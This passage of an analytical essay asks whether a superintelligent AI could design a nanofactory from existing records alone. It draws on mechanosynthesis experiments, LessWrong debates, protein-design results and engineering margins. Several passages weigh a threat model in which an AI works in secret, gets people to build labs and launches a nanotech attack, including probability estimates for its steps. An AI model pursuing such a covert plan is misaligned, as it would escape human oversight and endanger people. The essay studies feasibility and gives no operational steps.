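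These simulations took far more computing. They used over 100,000 processor hours, or more than eleven years on one processor, according to Christine's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, a post on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. titotal found it strange that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but didn't feel expert enough to reject the result.

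The reversal partly supports people who trust thought alone. Without any laboratory work, the theorists found reasons to change their minds about a tool that several of them had invented. A sealed-off thinker could do the same, and could run thousands of simulations instead of five, pulling the tool away more slowly in each.

However, both papers used DFT, and neither team could compare its simulations with a real tool. A reader would have had good reason to give up on the germanium tool in 2004 and to build it in 2006. The later calculation is probably better, but it's hard to say how much better, or whether an even larger one would reverse the result again. No laboratory has reported trying this tool on diamond, so the question is still open.

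Meanwhile the theory kept growing. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, which Freitas and Merkle published in 2008, describes nine tools that together could build diamond. The project behind it worked out 65 reaction sequences, including some for reloading the tools and making new tools. Freitas also wrote about possible uses for a nanofactory. His list of works, *Nanomedicine, Nanorobotics, Nanofactories, Molecular Assemblers and Machine-Phase Nanotechnology Publications*, includes works on mechanical red blood cells (1998), a machine for reproducing fine whiskey (2016) and robots for styling hair (2024).

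The theorists knew that many problems were unsolved. The Nanofactory Collaboration's long list of them includes how often stray molecules from the walls, seals and handles would contaminate the workspace, and what designs would stop a half-built part from rearranging itself.

### Ten months on diamond

Only one experimental group joined the Collaboration, that of the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He joined as a critic, having argued at length with the nanofactory designer Chris Phoenix in 2004. Moriarty thought that even the simplest of the proposed reactions was close to impossible in practice. For example, he questioned how one tool would find another to remove hydrogen from it. But he was willing to try, and a five-year programme of experiments began in October 2008 with about $3 million in funding.

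Moriarty's group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. They needed an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between a tip and a surface. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether they had added an atom. Moriarty told titotal that other groups had also struggled, and that another laboratory was the first to image the individual atoms of a diamond surface with this kind of microscope.

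The trouble was mostly with the microscope's tip, which must end in a suitable arrangement of a few atoms to image single atoms. Touching the surface can ruin that arrangement. On silicon this hardly matters, because an experimenter can apply a pulse of voltage or push the tip gently into the surface to give it a fresh silicon end. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the tip lost its shape, the group had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones, which develop large flat areas when heated to about 1,200°C with an electric current and left to cool.

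After about a year the group switched to silicon and succeeded. The atoms on the surface they used sit in tilted pairs, like small seesaws, and the group learned to flip a pair from one tilt to the other by pushing it with the tip. This made the pair a mechanical switch two atoms across. No atom joined or left the surface, so this wasn't a step in building anything, but the group had moved the atoms using mechanical force alone.

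Mann and Peng's calculations couldn't have revealed the problem with the tip. They model what happens once an undamaged tool of known structure is already above the right spot. In a laboratory, nobody has arranged the last few atoms of an ordinary tip, and they change whenever something goes wrong. A theorist could simulate a tip crashing into diamond, but would first have to guess which atoms were at its end, and the simulation still wouldn't show how many days the repairs would take.

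Moriarty did foresee much of the trouble. His group had been pushing buckyballs, which Smalley helped discover, around on silicon. In 2004 he wrote that getting a tip that both shows atoms clearly and moves molecules reliably takes a lot of time and patience. He also wrote that he had lost count of the experiments in which a molecule stuck to the tip permanently, which was in effect Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem.

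### The microscope turned upside down

When titotal's essay came out in 2023, the Collaboration had been inactive for about a decade. titotal judged the research fairly dead and wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe (the general name for these microscopes).

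Some of the Collaboration's members were still at work, however. Damian Allis, a chemist who had done calculations on tools with Freitas and Merkle, describes the history of their company, Nanofactory Corporation, in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. He joined it in 2008, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it is now CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the papers it published in 2026, including the one in which Cowie and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon.

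The company solved the problem of the tip by turning the microscope upside down. Ordinarily, one sharp tip scans a flat surface, and the result depends on the atoms at the tip's end. In the Ottawa microscope, the moving part is a small silicon chip whose flat top serves as the building site. Below it, many identical molecules stand on another piece of silicon, and each can act as a tip. Chemists made these molecules in bulk, so their structure is known exactly. If one has landed badly or has already delivered its carbon, the experimenters move to the next without having to repair anything.

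Each molecule is a small diamond-like cage with three legs. At the top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a protective cap. Cowie and colleagues placed a pair in four steps:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the coating of the silicon chip with pulses of voltage, which left two reactive silicon atoms on either side of a groove.
2. They knocked the iodine off a molecule, well away from the building site.
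3. They lined the molecule up with the groove, turned off the voltage, and brought the chip closer by 0.05 nanometres at a time, taking an image after each attempt, until the molecule's appearance changed.
4. As the chip drew back, the bond between carbon and germanium broke. The carbon pair then tipped over and bonded to the other silicon atom, so that it bridged the groove.

The images don't show chemical bonds directly, so the team identified what it had made by comparing the images with simulated ones. It also had a separate check from another experiment, which Allis describes, in which colleagues made the same carbon pairs on bare silicon by knocking the hydrogen off acetylene with electrons.

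### What the calculations got right

The bond energies alone didn't predict this success. The carbon is left behind only if its bond to germanium breaks before its bond to silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond, which slightly favours the wrong outcome. A simulation of the whole movement predicted that the carbon would stay, and in the laboratory it stayed more than nine times out of ten.

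On silicon without a hydrogen coating, the same molecule did much worse. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, from June 2026, reports that the molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The calculated bond strengths differed by only 0.03 electronvolts, which is smaller than the margin of error chemists usually aim for, and according to the paper this made the outcome hard to predict.

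The researchers then tried to make a tool that would always pull silicon out. They calculated that a carbon atom in place of the germanium would hold the pair more tightly, by about 0.28 electronvolts, so the silicon would give way instead. They also shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero instead of 4. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%. So the calculations were a good guide only when the difference in energy was large.

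Cowie and colleagues attached a second carbon pair to one they had already placed, making a chain of four carbon atoms across the groove, a structure nobody had reported before. They also made two such chains side by side. The four steps succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts, so the chance of getting all four right in a row was about 70%. This goes beyond pushing atoms around on a surface, because each new pair came from above and one bonded to carbon that was already there. But the result is still a few short chains on silicon, far from a solid three-dimensional part.

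A nanofactory would also have to be far more reliable. Building one of Phoenix's blocks out of solid diamond would take at least half a billion placements of two atoms each. To have an even chance of making no mistakes, a machine would need an error rate below one in 700 million. At a 93% success rate per step, the chance of getting through just a hundred steps is about one in a thousand. A machine could do better by correcting errors as it went, and the June paper shows a simple case in which researchers picked up a misplaced silicon atom.

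Allis writes that the 2026 results resolve the debate about whether mechanosynthesis is feasible. They settle much of the dispute with Smalley by showing that a tool can hold carbon firmly, bond it where the experimenters want it and release it. Whether anyone can build a factory on this principle is still an open question, and the results provide little evidence about diamond, on which nobody has reported placing even one carbon pair. The company has filed patents and doesn't publish its underlying data, which will make it harder for other laboratories to build on the work.

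### A failure of theory or of funding

titotal drew a general lesson from the Nottingham experiments. The calculations about the best tool for diamond turned out to be useless for building a nanofactory, at least until somebody could image diamond properly. This kind of practical problem is easy for a theorist to miss. On this view, a thinker without a laboratory would go on perfecting tools that nobody could use.

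The small budget could also explain the lack of success. The Nanofactory Collaboration values its members' time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or about $3.8 million in total. By comparison, the National Ignition Facility cost about $3.5 billion to build. Ten months of work by one university group is a very small test of a technology, and the group chose one of the most difficult surfaces to work on.

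Drexler's own plan would have reached diamond through protein machines and other intermediate stages. The Collaboration skipped these stages, which it considered a roundabout route, so the failure in Nottingham didn't test his plan. In a comment on titotal's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly talked about "covalently bonded" machines because the word "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond in this way. titotal objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds too.

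The funding explanation is right about Nottingham, and the later success on silicon supports it. The Canadian government helped pay for the work in Ottawa, and the June paper has 58 authors. But the money paid for a laboratory. The Collaboration had calculated 65 reaction sequences with little money, and more such calculations wouldn't have shown that diamond was so hard to image. In Ottawa, the researchers found by experiment that the germanium tool worked about half the time on bare silicon and nearly always on coated silicon.

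The theory was still useful. The idea of using a germanium atom to hold the carbon in Ottawa comes from tools that Merkle and Freitas worked out on paper more than twenty years earlier. Turning the microscope upside down required no new physics, so someone who knew what was wrong with ordinary tips could have thought of it by reasoning alone.

One of titotal's readers suggested imagining a galaxy of superintelligent machines with a million years to work on a nanofactory. titotal agreed that they would almost certainly succeed if a nanofactory is possible at all, but expected them to use simulations to narrow down the candidates and then make and test those that remained. titotal thought experiments would slow down an AI working in secret on Earth, because it would have to work at the pace of human technicians or first get people to build an automated laboratory. The reader thought a million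 superintelligent machines might need only a few years. The reader also guessed that there was about an even chance of someone eventually building a very powerful nanofactory of some sort, but only a 5% chance that diamond would be the material.

Forecasts in this field have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research. That may still be right, but less than three years later researchers achieved the step that titotal had described as too hard, though on an easier material.

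The theorists could have known some of the practical difficulties sooner. Moriarty described the trouble with tips in 2004, four years before his experiments on diamond began, so a designer with no laboratory could have read about it before they started.

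## Whether existing records can replace new experiments

Most people arguing about AI and nanotechnology care less about the man in the cave than about a thinker with a full library and no laboratory, because an AI trained on the internet starts out close to that position. People who think a library would be enough expect it to contain many more useful facts like Moriarty's warning about tips, including some that nobody has noticed.

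### Ten thousand engineers and a billion years

The fullest argument about the library took place on LessWrong, in the comments on titotal's 2023 essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. The founder of a nanotechnology company (the commenter who was wrong about DFT and exchange) wrote that simulations were nowhere near accurate enough to guide the reactions in a nanofactory. Getting started would take years of laboratory work, whether a person or a machine did it. A commenter called Veedrac replied that this described present methods, not the limits of a superintelligence. Veedrac didn't claim that a superintelligence would succeed, only that nobody had given a good reason why it couldn't. (The founder has since blanked these comments and marked one of them as no longer endorsed, so they may not reflect the founder's current view.)

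Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then suggested imagining 10,000 of the smartest human engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, who think about the problem for a billion years. They can use $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations in total for simulations, but can run effectively no useful experiments. He thought they might have a 40% chance of success, and that a superintelligence would be more capable than this group.

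The founder objected that $10^{30}$ operations would take the largest supercomputer 30,000 years, which is about right for a machine that does $10^{18}$ a second. Greenblatt had chosen $10^{30}$ as a rough guess at how much computing developers would one day use to create a powerful AI. Spread over a billion years, it comes to about $3\times10^{13}$ operations a second, which one good gaming graphics card can do.

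By titotal's figures for band gaps, this much computation would be enough for more than a hundred trillion GW calculations on 100 electrons, but not for a single LDA calculation on one of Phoenix's building blocks. A block of solid diamond that size has more than five billion outer electrons, and an LDA calculation that used all the available computation could handle only about 24 million.

However, the simulation budget doesn't include the team's own thinking. If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, a common but very rough estimate, the team's thinking would add up to about $3\times10^{35}$ operations, or 300,000 times the budget. An AI would have to think and run its simulations on the same computers. Greenblatt meant the team as a weaker stand-in for a superintelligence, but in this respect the team could be stronger.

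The founder answered "No, absolutely not" and offered another thought experiment. In it, the founder holds up some number of fingers behind their back. The same 10,000 people have a billion years to decide on a guess, but they can't look and they get only one try.

### Fingers and the digits of pi

The founder is right about the fingers. The library may show which numbers people tend to pick, but once the team has allowed for that, more thought won't help, any more than it would help them work out the name of titotal's cat.

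Chemistry is different, because the library has the Schrödinger equation, the masses and charges of the particles, and measurements on millions of substances. Once the designer has specified the atoms' positions and temperature, those laws and constants determine whether a germanium atom will release a pair of carbon atoms. The team can work this out without new observations if it can do the calculation.

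The digits of pi would be a better comparison. A laptop can find the millionth digit in seconds. The best known methods would take more than $10^{40}$ operations to find the $10^{40}$th binary digit, so a team limited to $10^{30}$ operations could only guess. Some questions in designing a nanofactory are within the team's reach, like the millionth digit, and others may take too much computation, like the $10^{40}$th. A few are like the fingers, such as which impurities are in the silicon that the builders will buy. The founder's comparison would be fair if the design depended on a question that the team could neither calculate nor avoid. It may, but the comparison is not evidence that it does.

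Greenblatt also suggested a historical test in which the same team gets every book that existed in 1900 and a huge amount of video of the world at that time. He thought the team would have a good chance of inventing nearly everything we have now, with each design working the first time, though many would be massively over-engineered. Planes seemed fairly easy to him, and rockets doable.

Rockets are a good example of what deduction can achieve. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. But Tsiolkovsky had shown that such rockets were possible, not how to build one that worked, and the engineers who built them blew up many of them. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around the world.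 He got the orbits right, but expected the satellites to have crews.

In the library of 1900, the standard figure for air pressure on a surface was about 50% too high. This is partly why the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They built a small wind tunnel and tested around 200 wing shapes. Other people had already published lower values, so Greenblatt's team would have noticed the disagreement. The team could also have studied the videos of birds. I would be more doubtful about the atomic bomb if the books stopped at 1900, when nobody knew that atoms had a nucleus.

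The founder called Greenblatt's test hindsight. Everything on Greenblatt's list already exists, so we know that it can be reached, but nobody knows that about nanofactories. Greenblatt's general view was that anything physically possible has a reasonable chance, say 50%, of being achievable with enough intelligence. The estimate this gives depends on how one divides up the question. If a nanofactory requires five independent inventions and each gets 50%, the nanofactory's chance is about 3% ($0.5^5$) rather than 50%.

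### What the library leaves out

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that a new kind of nanobot requires new experiments on how its parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already studied every chip on it. Nobody has such well-studied parts for nanomachines. The post accepts that the known laws of physics cover everything a nanobot would do, but says nobody can apply them to anything so large.

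In the comments, the author compared the problem to particle physics, where physicists had to build accelerators because other measurements provided no information about high energies. This comparison is also too strong, because physicists used accelerators to look for unknown laws, whereas the author thinks we already know the laws that matter for nanobots. Measurements on ordinary molecules therefore provide some information about nanobots, though perhaps not enough.

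Chemists often use *semi-empirical* methods, simplified models with constants that they adjust until the results match experiments. They have good ones for many materials, but the founder said they have almost no experiments to match for the reactions in a nanofactory. A thinker could use accurate calculations in place of experiments, as Luise and colleagues did for Skala, but that has worked best for small molecules made of light elements. A tool pressing on a surface involves many more atoms, and bonds that stretch until they break.

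The founder also wrote, not quite correctly, that the methods that need less computation can't predict how atoms rearrange themselves on the surface of silicon. On one silicon surface, the atoms settle into an elaborate pattern that repeats every seven atoms in each direction. In 1992 two groups used DFT to show that this pattern has a lower energy than a simpler rival. But experimenters had worked out the pattern in 1985, so the theorists knew which arrangement to try. A thinker without that experiment would have had to find it among a vast number of others.

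Many published results are also wrong. The founder mentioned careless technique, pressure to publish and occasional fraud, and asked how a thinker that can't repeat an experiment would know which results to believe. Millions of different models might each match part of the literature.

Suppose there are about a million such models, and each published result would rule out half of the remaining ones if it were certain to be right. Twenty results would be enough, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. If one result in ten is wrong, each provides only 0.53 bits and the thinker needs about 38. If three in ten are wrong, it needs about 170. Chemists have published millions of results, so errors alone wouldn't stop a thinker who read enough of them, as long as different laboratories make different mistakes. The thinker could also catch some of the errors, as Großmann and colleagues did with barium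 oxide.

The problem is much worse if the models make the same predictions for every published experiment and differ only on the new machine. Then no amount of reading can show which model is right, just as the spontaneous fission rates couldn't show which of Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues' two predictions for plutonium to trust.

### What closer reading could find

Veedrac thought a superintelligence could make progress in several ways without a laboratory, and the founder answered each of them.

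| Veedrac's suggestion | The founder's reply |
|---|---|
| Study existing data more closely, find regularities too complex for people, and prove simplifying rules from theory | Not much is left to find, because there are few relevant data |
| Invent better methods of simulation | People are doing this, but can't tell how accurate the methods are where there are no measurements |
| Find special cases with easier rules, or work through each plausible possibility | Human engineers are already very good at this |
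| Email a laboratory and ask for a few well-chosen measurements | No laboratory is equipped to make them |

Veedrac set the last suggestion aside because it involves new experiments. The founder's reply to it was probably wrong anyway. Another commenter had heard of two or three private companies working on the problem, and the Ottawa company already had years of relevant work behind it.

The reply about simulation is stronger, but the founder also gave an example that counts against it. Somebody had trained a model of the forces between atoms on calculations for crystals, and it worked very well for liquids and gases, which were not in its training data. A reader of the one-shot post said that one can check an approximation without a new experiment by comparing it with a slower and more accurate method, proving a limit on its error, or seeing whether it reproduces something already measured.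 For example, how water heats up depends on interactions among a very large number of molecules, and anyone can look up the measurements.

The post's main critic argued more broadly that people have to keep checking their ideas against the world because they make so many mistakes. A mind that made far fewer, on this view, could combine many weak clues into overwhelming evidence. The arithmetic supports this. If each of 100 independent clues is 10% more likely when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, together they multiply the odds in its favor by $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000.

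The clues have to be independent, though, and large enough to detect. The Sun's gravity slightly reddens its light, so the critic suggested that any photograph taken in sunlight contains evidence for general relativity. But the shift is only about two parts in a million, or 0.001 nanometres for green light, whereas a camera's green filter lets through a band roughly 100 nanometres wide. Paint, haze and the camera's colour settings change the picture far more, and averaging more photographs wouldn't remove those effects unless the thinker knew exactly how each one worked.

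*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short explainer, adds that people extract far less from their experiments than they could. It also says that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more information than noticing it. This is true when information is measured in bits. Picking out one design from $10^{30}$ takes about 100 bits, and going from even odds to 99.9% takes only ten more. But those ten bits may be the hardest to get if they can only come from testing a machine that nobody has built.

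The explainer's best suggestion is that a fast theorist could search all possible routes to a technology and choose the one that needs the fewest experiments. Human researchers rarely do this. A thinker who had read more about surfaces than the Nottingham group might have begun with silicon.

In another LessWrong discussion, someone claimed that people need only a good theory of proteins to develop nanotechnology, and asked whether a million super-Einsteins could fail to find one in a thousand years. Their opponent pointed out that experts in such fields usually ask for more experiments and better laboratories, while clever graduate students are easy to find. This is good evidence about what limits human scientists today, but weaker evidence about what would limit minds far better than any graduate student's.

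### The estimate of over 99%

Three of titotal's five tasks cover Yudkowsky's route from ordered proteins through a crude nanofactory to better machinery, and the other two concern the attack that follows. titotal estimated a more than 99% chance that at least one of the five is incomputable in practice (too hard to get right in the first few tries), even for an AI that could read the whole record of human experiments.

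Part of that 99% has nothing to do with nanotechnology. Besides the easy first task of persuasion, titotal thought that the third, modelling how the crude factory builds the better one, needn't be exact, because mistakes there would do little harm. Suppose those two have a 95% and a 90% chance of success. For all five to come to 1%, each of the other three would need about 23%, if they are independent. The chance of getting as far as the better machinery would then be

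$$0.95\times0.23\times0.90\approx0.20$$

With these numbers, which aren't titotal's, someone could accept the estimate for the whole plan and still give the AI a one in five chance of making a nanofactory.

The tasks probably aren't independent either. A mind that could model a protein machine accurately would probably be good at modelling other molecular machines. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some powerful general method exists, which would give each of the three hard tasks a 90% chance of success, and that without it each has only a 10% chance. Each task then has a 26% chance overall. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives less than 2% for all three, but the right answer is

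$$0.2\times0.9^3+0.8\times0.1^3\approx0.15$$

A better theory of molecules would help less with the last two tasks, which involve the human body and the whole planet, so the true effect would be smaller. The plan also can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest task, however closely the tasks are linked. If titotal is right that one of them is nearly impossible, then the plan is nearly impossible too.

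The optimists aren't especially confident. The critic of the one-shot post wouldn't bet either way at even odds on a superintelligence designing nanobots without experiments, and would choose "yes" only if forced. Greenblatt's team gets 40%. Nobody in either discussion derived a probability from an account of the work involved. Epoch AI pointed out in July 2026 that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be for them. Epoch suggests defining one technology precisely, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can control, and then estimating how long they would take.

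### How programs learned to predict proteins

Proteins provide the best evidence of how much existing records can do. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. If each amino acid could take only three positions, a chain of 100 would have about $10^{47}$ possible shapes. Simulating the folding directly is also very slow, because the simulation has to advance about a femtosecond at a time. A protein that folds in a millisecond needs a trillion steps.

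In his reply to the one-shot post, Yudkowsky said people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. He had thought this was the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins specially chosen to fold predictably. Then in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program far from superintelligent, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. Yudkowsky said the post's style of reasoning would have ruled out this result.

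He is right that a problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be solvable, but AlphaFold didn't work from first principles. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that experimenters had been adding to since 1971 and that held about 170,000 structures by the time AlphaFold was trained. It also compared related proteins from many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the evolutionary record indicates which parts of the chain are close together. The founder at first wrote that AlphaFold had learned from simulations, which would have made it a much better example of pure calculation.

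This is still encouraging for a thinker with a library. Experimenters had measured those structures for other reasons, and the archive held enough information to infer the general rule before anyone knew how to do so. Researchers later retrained OpenFold, an open copy of the program, on much smaller samples and found that it still predicted many proteins well. The archive had about 50,000 structures in 2008, so better analysis might have solved much of the problem then, although fewer protein sequences were available for comparison.

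Nanomachines made of diamond or silicon have no such archive. The Ottawa papers report only a few hundred attempts with each of a few tools. The one-shot post adds that proteins are an unusually favourable case because they all consist of the same simple units, and that knowing a protein's shape doesn't tell you everything it does. A commenter noted that AlphaFold is less reliable for some parts of proteins, such as long loops, and that small errors would add up in a design that had to work first time.

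### How often new proteins work

Protein designs are harder to check against the archive, because nobody has measured a protein that doesn't exist yet. The usual test is to design a *binder*, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, then make it and see whether it sticks. BindCraft, a design program published in *Nature* in 2025, had success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the laboratory results:

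| What the models designed | Tested | Bound to the target | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small new binders for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New sequences for fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

For the small binders, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes from the known structures of the targets, while specialised programs supplied the amino acids and chose which designs to test. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successful designs bound one target and only one bound another. 凤凰网 compares the 10.9% success rate with the 19% that RFdiffusion, an older specialised program, achieved in its original paper, but success varies so much between targets that the comparison is weak evidence of which is better.

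A few years ago, designers often had to test thousands of candidates to find one that worked, so a rate of one in nine is impressive for a model that wasn't built for biology. It's also the kind of result that a sealed-off thinker could produce, up to the point where somebody tests the designs. The thinker would have 322 proteins and no way to find out which 35 of them work, although it could rank them by how confident it was. (Trying many designs at once would help, but only if somebody reports back or the failures do no harm.)

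The odds are much worse for a machine with several parts. If it needs ten new connections between proteins, each with an independent 10.9% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about two in ten billion. At 70% each, the success rate for the redesigned loops, that chance would be nearly 3%. But the loops were changes to existing antibodies, and a new machine would have fewer working parts to start from.

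### From a binder to a machine

A binder only has to stick to one thing. oaoage notes that even for a medicine, researchers have to test whether it sticks to anything else, whether it is stable, whether it has the desired effect and whether it is safe. A machine part must also let go at the right moment, use energy to move in the right direction, and avoid sticking to the many other parts around it. A bacterial ribosome, which builds proteins, contains more than fifty proteins and three large RNA molecules. titotal similarly argued that the designer of the crude nanofactory in Yudkowsky's scenario would have to predict how the proteins respond to outside signals as well as what shape they fold into.

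Existing records weren't enough to show researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute how to simplify a living cell. They wanted to make a bacterium with as few genes as possible. They started from a natural bacterium whose whole genome they had already sequenced, so they didn't have to invent any parts and only had to decide what to leave out. Their first design, which relied mainly on what biologists already knew, didn't produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes one at a time to see which ones mattered, and found many that a cell can survive without but needs to grow well.

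After three rounds of designing, building and testing, researchers had a working cell with 473 genes in 2016, but they didn't know what 149 of those genes did. Other researchers have since suggested functions for dozens of them by comparing the proteins they encode with those in existing databases, so some of the missing knowledge was already on record.

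## Designing around what cannot be predicted

The Venter Institute's bacterium lives and divides, although its makers didn't know what almost a third of its genes did. Engineers are often in this position, and optimists about the sealed-off thinker reply that a designer doesn't have to predict everything. The range of possible designs is enormous, and the designer only needs to find one whose unpredictable details don't matter. The main critic of *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* made this argument, quoting at length from Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* (2013).

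### Water in a pipe

Drexler gives the example of water flowing through a pipe. Fast-flowing water is turbulent, and nobody can predict its eddies for long, because tiny differences grow. He compares this to a shot at pool in which one ball hits a second, which hits a third, and so on. If each impact made an error ten times larger, an error the width of an atom would grow to a metre after ten impacts. Yet the water comes out of the tap at a steady rate, because the swirling stays within limits and the pipe contains it.

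An engineer can calculate the flow from

$$\Delta p=f\,\frac{L}{D}\,\frac{\rho v^2}{2}$$

where $\Delta p$ is the pressure lost along a pipe of length $L$ and diameter $D$, $\rho$ is the density of the water and $v$ is its average speed. The friction factor $f$ sums up the effect of all the eddies. If $f$ turned out to be twice what the engineer had assumed, the flow would fall by 29%, and a pipe about 15% wider would have made up for it. So someone who is unsure about $f$ can buy a slightly wider pipe and stop worrying.

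The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, credits Drexler with the general point and gives everyday examples. We can build levees high enough for the worst flood in a century even though we can't predict the next flood, and we can sterilize a scalpel in an autoclave without knowing which germs are on it.

In each case, though, somebody knew how bad the unpredictable part could get. Engineers' charts for $f$ go back to experiments in the 1930s, when Johann Nikuradse glued sand to the insides of pipes and measured the flow. People were designing waterworks long before computers could calculate $f$ from the laws of fluid motion, which they can now do for simple pipes at moderate speeds.

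### How wide a margin has to be

The wider pipe has a *design margin*, extra strength, size or tolerance that lets a design work even when some quantities are known only roughly. In an excerpt on the blog Farnam Street, Drexler imagines that an engineer's predictions might be wrong by 10% for reasons nobody understands. A scientist would want to find the reasons, but the engineer can add a 50% margin and continue without them. If a beam designed for 150% of its expected load is 10% weaker than calculated, and the load is 10% heavier, the beam is still 23% stronger than it needs to be.

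Margins also reduce the amount of information a designer needs, which weakens the argument from missing data. The designer of the imaginary machine that depended on thirty quantities, each with ten possible values, needed about 100 bits because the design had to match every value exactly. If a sturdier version works with five of the ten values for each quantity, its designer needs only one bit per quantity, or 30 bits in all. If it works with all ten values of some quantity, the designer doesn't need to know that quantity. Similarly, a thinker that can't tell which of two theories is true can sometimes find a design that works under both.

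In chemistry, the margin is often a difference in energy. If two reactions compete at room temperature and the unwanted one has a barrier $\Delta$ electronvolts higher, it happens about $e^{-\Delta/0.026}$ times as often as the other. To keep errors down to one in a billion, roughly what one of Phoenix's building blocks would require, $\Delta$ must be at least 0.54 eV. If a designer's calculations might be off by 0.2 eV, a calculated difference of 0.54 eV could leave the error rate two thousand times too high, so the designer could look for a pair of reactions with a calculated difference of 0.74 eV. The Ottawa researchers did something similar when they changed one atom in their tool to widen an energy difference, and the new tool removed a silicon atom every time.

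But the margin has to be larger than the error, and designers can badly misjudge the size of the error. The National Ignition Facility's laser could deliver about 6% more energy than the models predicted it would need, which wasn't nearly enough. Frisch and Peierls would have had to multiply their 600-gram estimate by more than seventy.

Sometimes a design also has no room for a safety margin. Engineers can make a wing stronger by making it heavier, but only until the aircraft is too heavy to fly. A mechanosynthesis tool has to hold its carbon tightly enough not to drop it on the way to the surface, but loosely enough to leave it there, so a larger margin at one step means a smaller margin at the other.

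### Exploratory engineering

Drexler used margins of this kind to study machines that nobody can build yet, a method he calls *exploratory engineering*. It starts from thoroughly tested physical laws and uses cautious estimates throughout. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his example of the space rocket. In the early twentieth century, nobody could have built one large enough to reach orbit. But engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, so those who studied the question were confident that multistage rockets would work.

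The calculation is short. A rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed $v_e$, and whose mass falls from $m_0$ to $m_1$ as it burns its fuel, gains a speed of

$$\Delta v=v_e\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket would have to be 96% fuel, which leaves very little for tanks, engines and cargo. If three stages contribute equally and each drops off when it is empty, each burn uses only 65% of the rocket's mass at the start of that burn, or 71% if the exhaust speed is 2.5 kilometres per second. The case for staging therefore doesn't depend on knowing exactly how good the engine will be, though the calculation doesn't show how to keep the engine from exploding.

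Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes Drexler as saying that such work aims for "lower bounds to the performance achievable" with devices that physics allows. A lower bound shows that the best possible machine is at least that good. A designer who only wants a lower bound doesn't need to know a material's exact strength, just a value that it is sure to exceed. Drexler therefore rejected any device that would require materials stronger than those known or described by accepted models. An upper bound is much harder to establish because it has to cover every design anyone might think of.

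According to conversation notes published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler said *Nanosystems* argued that a range of manufacturing systems are feasible in principle. He doesn't present the result as a blueprint, and has written that standard engineering delivers artifacts while "exploratory engineering delivers knowledge" (quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*).

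The computer scientist Nick Szabo took the same view in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994). When people asked why nanotechnologists talked so much and built nothing, he answered that their purpose was to find out what could be built, much as theorists of computing work out which problems are easy, hard or impossible and leave others to write the programs. He excluded wormholes, because the physics is too new, and long-range weather forecasts, because they would require a scientific breakthrough. But he also thought computer simulations could already show with reasonable confidence that a machine would work, which is a much stronger claim.

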